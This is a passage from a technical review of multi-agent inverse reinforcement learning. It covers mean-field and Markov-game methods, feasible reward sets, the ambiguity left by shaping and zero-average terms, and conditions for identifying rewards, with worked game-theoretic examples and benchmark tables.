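Necessity fails for bonuses that depend only on the mean field. Paying every agent 5 whenever half the population is on the left changes no equilibrium, since no agent can affect the payment, but the bonus does not have the required form. (The proof of necessity tests only one bonus, a charge for moving left in a two-move version of the game. It also finds the new equilibrium by maximising the average reward, which puts a quarter of the agents on the left instead of none. The equilibrium does change, so the example still works.)

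Rewards that depend only on the population are therefore a further source of ambiguity. In one of the paper's test games, for example, firms decide whether to invest in product quality, and each firm's reward falls by 0.2 times the average quality in the market. No firm can influence that average, so we cannot infer the 0.2 from its behaviour.

The learned potential does not remove the ambiguity caused by shaping either, because r may depend on the action and can absorb shaping terms, as in MA-AIRL. The paper claims only to mitigate the effect of shaping.

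### Tests on simulated populations

The experiments used five games: investment, malware spread, virus infection, a version of rock-paper-scissors, and Left-Right. The methods learned rewards from 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The experimenters then changed the transitions and computed the best policy under each learned reward. The table gives averages over ten runs. Policy deviation measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the expert's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all steps and states, so lower is better. Returns are calculated with the ground-truth reward.

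| Game | Deviation, MF-AIRL | Deviation, MFIRL | Deviation, population-level method | Return, expert | Return, MF-AIRL | Return, MFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 | −35.87 | −35.19 | −35.92 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 | −18.90 | −18.49 | −18.82 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 | −1.24 | −1.71 | −2.16 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 | 93.16 | 93.36 | 91.28 |
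| Left-Right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.64 | −1.70 | −1.93 |

MF-AIRL had the lowest deviation in every game, but by a small margin in three of them. In three games it also earned more than the expert. This is possible because the expert gives up some reward to act randomly, so a policy that earns more must be less random.

The paper attributes the good transfer partly to the potential function. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the other two methods also lack a model of noisy behaviour. The noise model clearly matters, since MFIRL had slightly lower deviation in all five games when the demonstrators made no mistakes, but MF-AIRL again had the lower deviation in all five at a temperature of only 0.1.

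### Restricting the reward in mean-field games

Other methods limit which rewards the analyst considers. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) builds the reward from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another, the recovered policy had less than a tenth of the error obtained with a linear reward that had about as many parameters.

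A more flexible class of rewards can also contain more shaping terms. Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards in their class may explain the same demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy then selects a policy rather than a reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends the approach to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and it too measures success by how closely the policies match.

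Stronger restrictions on the game can make more of the reward identifiable. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) considers games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In these games, the mean and covariance fully describe the population, and the paper derives identifiability results from how they change over time.

All these methods assume that everyone in the population has the same reward. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*. They infer a hidden type for each demonstration, such as a taxi driver's trip preferences, and a reward function that takes the type as an input. They seek a reward with the same equilibrium as the ground-truth reward, and a shaped version of the ground-truth reward would also meet this goal.

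### Averaging over the other agents

With only a few agents, each one's choices matter to the others, so a mean field is a poor summary. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, model the agents separately, without adversarial training. Their method, MAMQL, learns the averaged action value Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) that appears in the definition of quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The QRE formula turns these values directly into a policy, so MAMQL needs no classifier or separate policy network. It also reduces the number of values each agent needs, for example from 81 per state to 3 when there are four agents with three actions each.

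The values imply an opponent-averaged reward,

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ · (average of Vᵢ(s′)),

where the average is over the other agents' actions and the next state. MAMQL's training objective comes from IQ-Learn, a 2021 method for one agent. It pushes down the value of the starting states and pushes up R̄ᵢ − R̄ᵢ²/4 on the pairs of states and actions in the experts' data.

Without the squared term, this objective would give a reward and its shaped versions the same score, because the changes in starting value and in R̄ᵢ cancel. The squared term favours the version with the smallest squared rewards on the experts' data. This tie-breaker is a convention, like those of Ng and Russell.

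A second step looks for a full reward Rᵢ(s, a) whose average over the others' actions equals R̄ᵢ. With four agents and three actions, that gives 3 equations for 81 unknowns in each state, so the method needs another penalty to select a solution. As with MA-AIRL, the data do not determine how an agent's reward depends on the others' actions. MAMQL has no potential function and does not restrict the form of the reward, so it does not remove any of the ambiguity.

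Haynam and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point or purple gems together for 6. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the driving task, four cars drive through a junction. The table gives average returns.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
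| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the expert at the junction but earned 54% of the expert's return in Overcooked. It converged within 4,000 to 13,000 episodes on average, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The objective can use recordings alone, but Haynam and colleagues let the learners practise in the environment because this worked better.

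They also report that the squared error of MAMQL's rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most steps in these tasks give no reward, so a reward function close to zero everywhere would also have a small error.

### Learning from a fixed recording

*MA-UITD*, from October 2026, describes a method that learns only from recorded states and joint actions. It doesn't need a simulator or known transition probabilities, and it can handle continuous actions.

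The method assumes that agent i receives its reward for arriving in a state, and that this reward is a weighted sum of learned features: rᵢ(s′) = x(s′) · wᵢ. The agents share the features x, but each has its own weights wᵢ. A successor feature is the expected discounted sum of a feature over an agent's future states. For example, if a feature indicates whether the agent is at a landmark, its successor feature is the expected time the agent will spend there, with later steps counting for less.

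The method averages these totals over what the agent believes the others will do, which gives belief-conditioned successor features Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ). They satisfy

Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average of [x(s′) + γ Ψ̄ᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)],

where aᵢ′ is the agent's next action. The averaged action value is then Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ. Training alternates between two tasks. One adjusts Ψ̄ᵢ and wᵢ so that recorded actions score higher than alternatives, and the other makes x and Ψ̄ᵢ satisfy the equation above on consecutive recorded steps. The recordings themselves supply the average over other agents, on the assumption that each agent correctly predicts how the others behave.

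Requiring the reward to depend only on the arrival state reduces the ambiguity. If each move has a certain outcome, a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) meets this requirement only if all the states that lead to the same s′ have equal potentials. But an agent that cannot predict the others' moves faces uncertain outcomes. Then only averages over those outcomes have to agree, so more rewards remain compatible with the behaviour. The paper therefore seeks a compatible reward and does not claim to identify the true one.

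The restriction can also exclude the ground-truth reward. In the Go/Wait game, the players receive 10 or 2 for reaching the same final state from different places, and a reward that depends only on the arrival state cannot express this difference. The method would have to use something like the shaped version, which gives 9 for arriving in s₁ and 1.8 for arriving in s₂. Recording the route in the state would fix this.

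The simulated tests covered a cooperative task in which agents spread out over landmarks, a contest in which an adversary pushes another agent away from its target, and a version of Gems. The table gives Pearson correlations between learned and ground-truth rewards on new recordings, averaged over three training runs with discrete actions.

| Method | Spreading out | Contest, adversary | Contest, other agent | Gems |
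|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.940 | 0.564 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.641 | 0.178 | 0.581 | 0.230 |
| MAMQL | −0.140 | 0.081 | −0.003 | 0.142 |

MAMQL's rewards were almost unrelated to the true ones, even in Gems, where its policy earned 72% of the expert's return. In the spreading task, MA-AIRL imitated the experts better than MAMQL did, whereas Haynam and colleagues found the opposite in their tasks. MA-UITD's designers ran this comparison, and in the spreading task they gave its reward network the distances between agents and landmarks, which matter most there. The other methods received the same information, but a correlation of 0.94 would be harder to reach from raw positions.

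With continuous actions, correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary to 0.83 in the spreading task. In Gems, the learned policy earned 3.98 and the experts earned 3.34, so the policy did not reproduce their behaviour exactly.

The method was then applied to five pairs of mice that had to enter the same zone to obtain a reward. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The analysis allowed the inferred reward to depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between the two. Leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on where they were, while followers' inferred rewards rose sharply near their partner (P = 0.026 for the difference between the roles at short range).

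This finding is harder to check because nobody knows a mouse's true reward function. A follower may value its partner's company, or may stay close only because both mice must be in the zone to get the reward. In the second case, the inferred reward for closeness would be the value of that later reward, which shaping has moved to an earlier step.

*MA-UITD* also warns that demonstrations give little evidence about rewards in states they do not cover. Reward estimates in those states depend largely on the analyst's choice of penalties and network type, and need more data before anyone relies on them.

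### Recordings of agents that are still learning

Agents that have settled into an equilibrium show few of the choices they would make against different opponents. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) use recordings from before play settles. They assume that each agent keeps a score for every action, chooses higher-scoring actions more often, and after each round moves each score towards what that action would have earned against the others' latest actions. The method searches for the payoffs that make the recorded sequence of choices most likely.

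In a simpler model, where each agent responds noisily to the others' current actions, An and Du prove that choice frequencies identify the difference in an agent's payoff between any two of its own actions, holding the others' actions fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an analyst could then recover the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the gain from defecting against a defector, not only their average. But adding 5 to an agent's payoff whenever the other defects changes neither gain, so the analyst still could not tell whether the agents prefer mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The method has no potential function, and it needs a convention to settle the remaining ambiguity, such as making an agent's payoffs sum to zero for each combination of the others' actions.

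In simulations with up to 300 agents, the method recovered payoff differences well when the assumed learning rule was correct. Predictions became much worse when the assumed amount of randomness was wrong. The method also requires data in which agents try enough actions against enough combinations of the others' actions, and a recording of experienced players may lack that variety.

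## Which rewards fit the same equilibrium, 2021 to 2025

Each method so far returns a single reward, and a penalty, a prior or the course of training determines which of the many fitting rewards it returns. From 2021, several papers instead described the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the observed joint policy is an equilibrium. Potential functions account for the whole set when there is one agent with noisy choices, but for only a small part of it in a game.

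### Every reward that fits one agent

Suppose that one agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, and the analyst knows its policy π, the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature λ. A theorem by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021), which Freihaut and Ramponi restate and prove, then gives the rewards that fit:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

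Here V can be any function of the state. Each V gives exactly one reward, and V is the agent's value function under that reward.

To see why, add the discounted value of the next state to both sides. The left side becomes Q(s, a), so Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). Since the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, the softened maximum λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / λ) equals V(s), so V solves the value equations. Kang proves that one round of updating shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size, so these equations have only one solution. The agent's policy is then exp((Q − V) / λ), which is π. Conversely, any reward that produces π has some value function, and rearranging the same equations puts the reward in the form above.

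Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions. Magnac and Thesmar reached this result in 2002, and the later work adds a formula for every reward that fits. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 numbers. The policy provides three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in total, which leaves the 100 values of the value function V free.

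For example, suppose an agent has one state and two actions and chooses the first action 90% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If V is 0, the rewards are −0.11 and −2.30, so the agent seems to be avoiding penalties. If V is 23, they are about 2.2 and 0, so it seems to be seeking a prize.

If V is zero in every state, the reward is λ log π(a | s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching for the best reward of this form is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Copying behaviour is therefore a special case of inferring a reward, with every state's value fixed at zero. Such a reward transfers badly because V = 0 solves its value equations whatever the transitions are, so the agent would repeat its old policy in any changed environment.

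Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error excludes changes to the reward that don't affect the training objective, such as shaping.

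### One observed equilibrium in a game

If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti et al., 2021) uses this fact to learn rewards for one agent at a time. The method keeps all agents but one at their demonstrated policies, runs a single-agent method on the remaining one, and repeats this for each agent. If each run is accurate to within ε, the demonstrated policies are an equilibrium of the learned rewards to within ε.

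A second guarantee bounds the regret of new policies trained on the learned rewards, again one agent at a time. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. In one-step games with N agents, the new policies' regret under the ground-truth rewards exceeds the demonstrators' by at most 2Nε. The proof requires that agents do not influence each other's transitions, which excludes most Markov games.

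The method did fairly well in a version of keep-away that did not meet that condition, with a regret of 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the experts and 41 for random play. But the agent seeking the target had a return of −6.50, compared with −3.84 for the expert. Either the new agents had reached a different equilibrium, or the search for better responses had missed some.

Many Markov games also require an estimate of the other agents' policies, and small errors in that estimate can greatly increase the bound on the error in returns. With two agents, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in each policy can raise the bound by as much as 4, and returns in this setting cannot exceed 10.

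Even with perfect estimates, the learned rewards describe each agent's behavior only against the opponents it had. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken. In their version, two drivers get −10 each if both go straight and 0 each if both swerve. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the demonstrations, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight.

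Fu and colleagues recovered a reward of 0.255 for the first driver if it swerves and −0.245 if it goes straight, whatever the second driver does. The second driver's reward was 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. Both drivers get their favourite outcome in this inferred game, which shows no sign of a conflict between them. If the second driver maximises its inferred reward against someone who always goes straight, it will go straight too, and they will crash.

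Freihaut and Ramponi set out to describe every reward that fits a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. For agent i, there are three cases:

- If all the agents take their equilibrium actions, the reward is Vᵢ(s) − γ · (average of Vᵢ(s′)), for any function Vᵢ.
- If only agent i departs from equilibrium, the reward is the same expression minus any amount that is zero or more.
- If any other agent departs, the reward can be any number.

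The printed formula also applies the first expression to the third case, which would rule out most games with the observed equilibrium, but the examples correctly leave those rewards free.

One of these examples is a stag hunt in which the analyst sees both hunters choose stag. The table gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's. The ground-truth payoffs come from a related example in Freihaut and Ramponi, and the other two columns are rewards that also fit.

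| Outcome | Ground truth | Fits, but loses an equilibrium | Fits, but adds equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First hunts stag, second hunts hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hunts hare, second hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Under the first alternative it is not, because stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Under the second, one hunter choosing stag and the other hare becomes an equilibrium. Two agents trained on that reward could settle there, although in the true game both would get nothing and the one hunting hare could gain 3 by switching to stag.

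In a game with many steps, the loss can be far larger. Freihaut and Ramponi consider two players who choose A or B once and then stay in the resulting state forever. If their choices match, each gets a reward on the first step and a reward of 1 on every later step. Otherwise, they get nothing. The analyst sees both choose A.

One reward that fits this behaviour gives 1 per step after a mismatch and −1 per step after both agents choose B, and both kinds of mismatch are equilibria under it. At γ = 0.95, agents that settle on a mismatch have a Nash imitation gap of 21 or 22, meaning that one of them could gain that much under the ground-truth reward if it alone switched. The gap grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), the fastest rate possible with bounded rewards.

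Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that returns a non-constant reward that fits the equilibrium. Their proof shows that fitting a single equilibrium does not guarantee good play. It does not show that every algorithm fails, because it chooses one bad reward that an algorithm might return.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore also define a smaller set, which contains only the rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. An analyst would rarely observe all of these equilibria, and even computing one is hard in large games. The definition also uses a strict inequality, so every deviation must lower the deviating player's payoff. No reward can meet this condition if the true game has an equilibrium in which a player randomises, because that player is indifferent between the actions it mixes. The usual weak inequality avoids this problem, but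 then the all-zero reward fits again, as do other rewards with additional equilibria.

### Noisy play reveals only an average

Under quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the demonstrations cover all the joint actions. This might seem to solve the problem, but each agent's policy depends only on averages over the others' actions. Applying the one-agent formula to agent i's problem gives

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = λ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + Vᵢ(s) − γ · (average of Vᵢ(s′)).

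The left side is the opponent-averaged reward, which MAMQL also computes. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, for two players, a reward fits the observed QRE exactly when its opponent average satisfies this equation for some Vᵢ. An analyst can choose any Vᵢ and any rewards for agent i under all but one of the opponent's actions, then solve for the rewards under the remaining action.

This leaves a kind of ambiguity that does not exist with one agent. Take any reward that fits and add a term Gᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. Suppose that

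Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Gᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = 0 for every state s and every action aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the others' actions. The new term averages to zero over the others' observed play, so agent i's average reward for each action stays the same. Its values and its policy therefore stay the same too. We can add such a term to every agent's reward, with a different one for each agent, and the observed joint policy is still a QRE.

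No potential function, including those MA-AIRL learns, can remove these zero-average terms, however well training goes. If a shaping term with potential Φ also averaged to zero, then for every state s, Φ(s) would equal γ times an average of Φ over the next states. This is impossible in the state where Φ is furthest from zero, unless Φ is zero everywhere.

Shaping terms and terms that average to zero together account for all the ambiguity when the analyst knows the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature. If two rewards fit the same equilibrium, then by the one-agent theorem their averages differ by a shaping term for some potential. Subtracting the corresponding shaping term from the difference between the full rewards leaves a term that averages to zero.

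For two agents with four actions each and 100 states, each agent's reward has 1,600 values. Observed play fixes 300 degrees of freedom, the potential leaves 100 free, and the zero-average terms leave another 1,200 free. Adding a third agent with four actions raises the total to 6,400. Observed play still fixes 300 and the potential still leaves 100 free, but the zero-average terms now leave 6,000 free.

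### A stag hunt with noisy hunters

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi work through a noisy stag hunt. Each hunter gets A if both hunt stag and D if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets B and the one hunting stag gets C. The ground-truth payoffs, from the table above, are A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0.

With temperatures of 2 for the first hunter and 1 for the second, the first hunts stag with probability 0.784 and the second with probability 0.894. (The February version gives the first temperature as 0.5, which produces these probabilities only if it is an inverse temperature.) The analyst knows the probabilities and temperatures and wants to find the payoffs.

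The first hunter's choices reveal how much hare is worth to it compared with stag, averaged over what the second hunter does:

0.894 · (B − A) + 0.106 · (D − C) = 2 · log(0.216 / 0.784) = −2.577.

The second hunter's choices give a similar equation:

0.784 · (B − A) + 0.216 · (D − C) = log(0.106 / 0.894) = −2.136.

If the analyst knows that both hunters have the same payoffs, two equations in two unknowns give B − A = −3 and D − C = 1. (The February version gives the first as 3, a sign error.) Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that noisy play rules out misleading rewards like the two in the table.

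This depends on the hunters having the same payoffs but different temperatures. If both temperatures were 1, both hunters would choose stag with probability 0.941. The two equations would then be identical, and infinitely many payoffs would solve them.

It also depends on the analyst knowing that the hunters have the same payoffs. If their payoffs may differ, the first hunter's have to satisfy only the first equation. The payoffs in all three rows below satisfy it, so each row predicts that this hunter hunts hare 22% of the time beside its usual partner. The last two columns give the predicted chance that it hunts hare beside a new partner, at the same temperature.

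| First hunter's payoffs | Both stag | Stag, partner hare | Hare, partner stag | Both hare | Hare, if partner always hunts stag | Hare, if partner always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18% | 62% |
| First alternative | 3 | 0 | 1.3 | −10 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Second alternative | 3 | 0 | 4 | −32.9 | 62% | almost 0% |

The first alternative differs from the ground truth by a term that averages zero. A hunter that hunts hare receives 1.3 more if its partner hunts stag and 11 less if its partner hunts hare. These changes cancel on average because its usual partner hunts hare only 10.6% of the time.

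The second alternative turns the stag hunt into a game like Chicken, in which the hunter wants to do the opposite of its partner. The second hunter's choices also fit payoffs of this kind, with −13.5 when both hunt hare. If both hunters have these payoffs, the only pure Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and neither is an equilibrium of the true game.

Noisy play can therefore also fit a different type of game. In the final version, Freihaut and Ramponi report a simulation, repeated 10,000 times, of a game with two players and two actions each. Rewards inferred from noisy play created no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the ground truth than rewards inferred from a Nash equilibrium. These results are evidence about typical rewards in the set, but they do not rule out extreme ones like the second alternative.

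Limits on the size of payoffs narrow the predictions. If the analyst knows that every payoff lies between 0 and 3, then D − C must lie between −3 and 1, and B − A between −3 and about −2.5. The first hunter will then choose hare between 18% and 22% of the time beside a partner who always hunts stag, and between 18% and 62% of the time beside one who always hunts hare. The first range is narrower because the hunter's usual partner nearly always hunts stag, so the data constrain that case much more.

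An analyst can also use the whole set to choose an action without settling on one reward. In the first hunter's place, beside a partner who always hunts hare, the analyst could lose up to 1 by choosing stag and up to 3 by choosing hare, compared with the better action. Choosing stag three quarters of the time and hare otherwise limits the expected loss to 0.75, whichever reward in the set is correct. Hare is the better choice in this case, and the mixture loses the full 0.75.

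### Does noise leave only one equilibrium?

The matching game has three equilibria at low temperatures, although Freihaut and Ramponi claim that noise leaves only one. They base this claim on a 2021 paper about multi-agent competition by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove. The claim is true at any temperature above zero in a one-step game between two players with exactly opposed interests, because the entropy bonuses make the first player's objective strictly concave and the second player's strictly convex, which leaves only one solution.

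The stag hunt is not a game of that kind. At temperatures of 2 and 1 it does have a single QRE. But if both temperatures are 0.25, the probability p that each hunter chooses stag must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 1) / 0.25)),

which has three solutions: about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.99999. The hunters may almost always choose hare or almost always choose stag, with the same payoffs and the same noise. When the two temperatures are equal, the equilibrium is unique only above about 0.28.

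Much of the theory still holds when the equilibrium is not unique. The formula for the opponent-averaged reward holds at any QRE, because agent i's problem has only one solution once we fix the others' policies. For the same reason, the zero-average terms do not depend on uniqueness. Fu and colleagues point out that their reduction to single-agent problems works in games with several equilibria, whereas they describe MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL as requiring a unique one.

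Predicting behavior requires a unique equilibrium, and so does a joint likelihood. An analyst who knows the hunters' payoffs and temperatures exactly still cannot tell whether they will choose stag 3% of the time or nearly always, because both are equilibria.

Even inferring rewards from one equilibrium at a time requires all the demonstrations to come from the same equilibrium. Suppose half of the recordings come from pairs who nearly always hunt hare and half from pairs who nearly always hunt stag. In the pooled data, each hunter appears to choose stag 51% of the time. An analyst who treats this as a QRE will infer that stag is worth only 0.01 more than hare on average. With a partner who actually hunted stag 51% of the time, stag would be worth 1.06 more.

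### What more data can settle

Freihaut and Ramponi also calculate how many samples an analyst needs when the transitions and policies are unknown. They assume a simulator that returns a next state for any state and joint action on request. For two players at a QRE, the number of samples that suffices is, apart from constants and logarithms,

γ² R²max |S| |A| |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴).

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions available to the two players, ε is the permitted error, and Δ is the lowest probability with which either player takes any action. For a pure Nash equilibrium, the formula is the same without Δ, and it can be extended to more players by using the product of all their numbers of actions. The requirement therefore grows exponentially with the number of players.

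Halving the permitted error multiplies the requirement by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000. The factor for rare actions, 1/Δ⁴, can be even larger. In the stag hunt at temperatures of 2 and 1, Δ is 0.106, so this factor is about 8,000.

Rare actions matter because the formula for a full reward divides by the probability of the opponent's action. If the analyst's value for B − A is off by 0.1, then D − C has to be off by about 0.85 for the first hunter's equation to balance. A small λ means less noise, which makes poor actions rarer and Δ smaller, so Freihaut and Ramponi have it backwards when they remark that a small λ can keep Δ large. If both hunters have a temperature of 0.25 and nearly always hunt stag, they choose hare about six times in a million.

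The factor γ² in the formula for QRE also needs care, because the proof multiplies the error from estimating policies by γ without justification. The formula would imply that a one-step game, where γ is effectively zero, requires no data, although the analyst still has to estimate the policies. The unjustified factor makes little difference when γ is close to 1.

These bounds concern the accuracy of the whole estimated set of rewards, so they are consistent with the examples in which a fitting reward leads to bad play. With enough samples, every reward in the true feasible set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. An equilibrium under an estimated reward is then nearly an equilibrium under its counterpart. But the ground-truth reward is only one member of the true set, and it cannot be identified from samples of the same equilibrium, however many there are.

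Choosing a reward from the set therefore requires some rule, and a simple one can work in a simple game. Freihaut and Ramponi tested one on two agents crossing a grid of nine squares to separate goals. They drew a reward at random, then looked for a reward close to it that fit the observed equilibrium and made deviating from that equilibrium reduce an agent's return as much as possible, a rule similar to Ng and Russell's maximum margin. When the grid stayed the same, copying the experts' policies worked better at first. When they added an obstacle, the copied policy left one agent unable to reach its goal, while agents trained on the chosen reward did better. The test changed the transitions but kept the goals separate, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would treat a partner with different habits.

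### Facing new opponents

Fu and colleagues propose a stronger requirement for that situation, which they call player-agnostic rationality. For every policy of the other agents, the best return agent i could achieve under the learned reward must be within ε of the best it could achieve under the ground-truth reward. The rewards they recovered in Chicken fail this test because those rewards do not depend on what the other driver does.

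The definition is not sufficient by itself because it compares the best returns, not the actions that achieve them. If we swap a driver's payoffs for swerving and going straight, the driver's best return against every opponent stays the same, but the wrong action now achieves it each time. The definition is also too strict in one respect, since a reward with 5 added to every payoff fails the test even though no decision changes. It is more useful alongside the requirement that the reward fit the demonstrations.

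One way to meet the requirement is to watch the same agent play against many different opponents. Fu and colleagues instead restrict the possible rewards until only one fits the observed behaviour, and test this in simulated auctions. Four bidders compete for an item, and each has a private valuation, the amount the item is worth to that bidder. The average valuations are 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders offer less than their valuations, by an amount that depends on their rivals.

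The researchers learned the first bidder's reward in two ways. One used a neural network that could represent many different payoffs. The other used the auction's known rules, in which the winner gets its valuation minus the price, and estimated only that bidder's average valuation. They then lowered the three rivals' average valuations by 1 and let all the bidders settle into a new equilibrium. The table gives the first bidder's average payoff.

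| How the first bidder chooses its bids | Original rivals | Rivals with lower valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of its old policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The learned valuation did almost as well as the true reward in both auctions. The neural-network reward did no better than copying against the new rivals, although the results for copying varied widely between runs. The auction's rules already specify how the rivals' bids affect the first bidder's payoff, so a reward whose only unknown is the valuation cannot include a zero-average term. The neural network had to learn the effect of the rivals' bids from one equilibrium.

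The restriction works only if it is true of the bidders. If a company bids partly to keep an item from a competitor, its own valuation of the item does not capture that motive. An analyst who assumes the standard payoff would attribute the extra bidding to a higher valuation, and could then overestimate what the company would offer once that competitor left the auction.

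## Conditions under which rewards can be recovered, 2021 to 2026

In the auction, an analyst could recover a bidder's valuation because the rules determined everything else about the bidder's payoff. In most settings the rules don't do this, so the analyst has to assume something about the form of the reward or observe the same agent in different circumstances. The theory behind the second approach is most complete for single-agent settings.

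### One agent in two environments

When one agent makes noisy choices, any function V gives a reward that fits its policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. An action value combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow, and a policy reveals only differences between these totals. A second policy can separate the two parts if it comes from an agent with the same reward but different transitions or a different discount factor.

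Take the Go/Wait game again, with the two players treated as one agent that chooses the joint action. Let x be the immediate reward for (Go, Go) in s₀ minus the reward for any other joint action there, and let y be the reward in s₁ minus the reward in s₂. At γ = 0.9, the frequencies of the joint actions show that

x + 0.9y = 7.2.

The ground-truth reward has x = 0 and y = 8. The shaped reward has x = 7.2 and y = 0, so it fits too. Now suppose that (Go, Go) and the other joint actions swap destinations, and the analyst watches the players adapt. Their new choices show that

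x − 0.9y = −7.2.

Only x = 0 and y = 8 satisfy both equations. The shaped reward fails because it still predicts a preference for (Go, Go). Observing a less patient agent in the original game would have led to the same x and y, because with γ = 0.5 its choices give x + 0.5y = 4.

In general, the reward recovered from the first environment has to equal the reward recovered from the second, for every state and action:

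λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ · (average of V₁(s′)) = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ · (average of V₂(s′)),

where each average uses the transitions of its own environment. With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values.

In a single environment, the analyst can change V₁ freely and adjust the reward to compensate. With two, the adjusted reward must also be consistent with the second policy, which is possible only if some change to V₂ alters the reward by the same amount for every state and action. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping: the reward is not identifiable if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change it in the same way. Constant potentials always do, so the reward can be recovered at best up to an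 added constant.

The equations also provide a check on the assumption that both agents have the same reward. If there are more equations than unknowns and the agents' rewards differ, the equations will usually have no solution.

Noise in an agent's choices helps recover its reward. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who studied agents that make no mistakes. Even with several well-chosen environments, they could recover a state-only reward only up to scale and a constant.

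### A condition that can be checked

Cao and colleagues stated their condition in terms of all possible pairs of functions, which makes it hard to verify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let P₁ᵃ and P₂ᵃ be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

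[ I − γ₁P₁ᵃ   I − γ₂P₂ᵃ ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The resulting matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the constant is the only change to V₁ and V₂ that leaves the equations satisfied. With three environments, a similar matrix needs rank 3|S| − 1.

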